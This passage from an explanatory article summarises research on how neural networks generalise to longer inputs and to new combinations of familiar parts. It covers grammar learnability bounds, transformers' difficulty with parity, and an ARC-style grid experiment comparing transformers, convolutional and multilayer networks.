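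*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) develops this idea. It proves that, in the worst case, no learner can succeed with shorter training strings than one that picks the simplest rule that fits them. Each context-free grammar, a type of grammar that can describe nested brackets, can be learned from strings up to some finite length, but no program can calculate a sufficient length from the grammar's size. Such a program would let us decide whether any two context-free grammars describe the same strings by comparing them up to that length, and this problem is undecidable.

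Real networks don't rank rules by the number of states. Shaw and colleagues' ordinarily trained transformer, described earlier, scored only 56.4% on parity at new lengths, although parity requires just two states. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, a 2025 paper by Xinting Huang and colleagues, examines which rules a transformer can extend to longer inputs. It considers an idealised form of training that favours small weights and rules that work the same way at every position. The theory predicts that transformers will succeed at copying strings with no repeated symbols, but fail at parity and at copying strings with repeats. In the paper's experiments, trained transformers largely matched these predictions.

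A rule that is simple for an automaton can be hard for a transformer, and the architecture and its training determine the prior that matters for longer inputs.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

A test input can also combine familiar parts in a new way. In *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) built such tests in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each input is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels with one coloured object, plus a bit that specifies which of two actions the network should perform. The actions move the object in different directions in one task and rotate it by 90 or 180 degrees in the other. The network has to produce the whole output image, and an answer counts only if every pixel is correct.

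The object's shape, its colour and the action each take two values, which makes eight combinations. Four appear in training. Three others are at distance 1, meaning they differ from the nearest training combination in one value. The last is at distance 2. Every value appears in training, so a network that had learned shape, colour and action as independent parts could handle all eight combinations.

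The researchers compared three common types of network: a transformer, a convolutional network and a plain multilayer network, each with about five million weights. All three did well on new images of the four training combinations. On the movement task at distance 1, the transformer got 40% of images right, while the other two each got no more than 10%. At distance 2, none of them got any images right.

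Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also designed two networks that copy pixels from the input to chosen positions in the output. One tends to copy whole rows and columns together, which suits the movement task, and it got every image in that task right, even at distance 2. The other lacks this tendency, and its accuracy on that task levelled off at around 80%. Copying rows and columns doesn't help with the rotation task, where both networks solved some of the distance 1 images but neither generalised properly. Enlarging the networks to about 80 million weights made little difference.

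The perfect score came from a built-in preference that happened to match one of the two tasks. In Bayesian terms, the designers had given the right rule more prior weight. When the researchers examined the last layer of their networks, they found that a network could reach near-perfect accuracy on new combinations without having learned separate, reusable parts. They recommend testing a network on several kinds of shift and inspecting its internal features, because success on one benchmark may reflect a bias that fits only that benchmark. The networks were small and trained from scratch on a single task, so the scores don't indicate how large pretrained models would perform.
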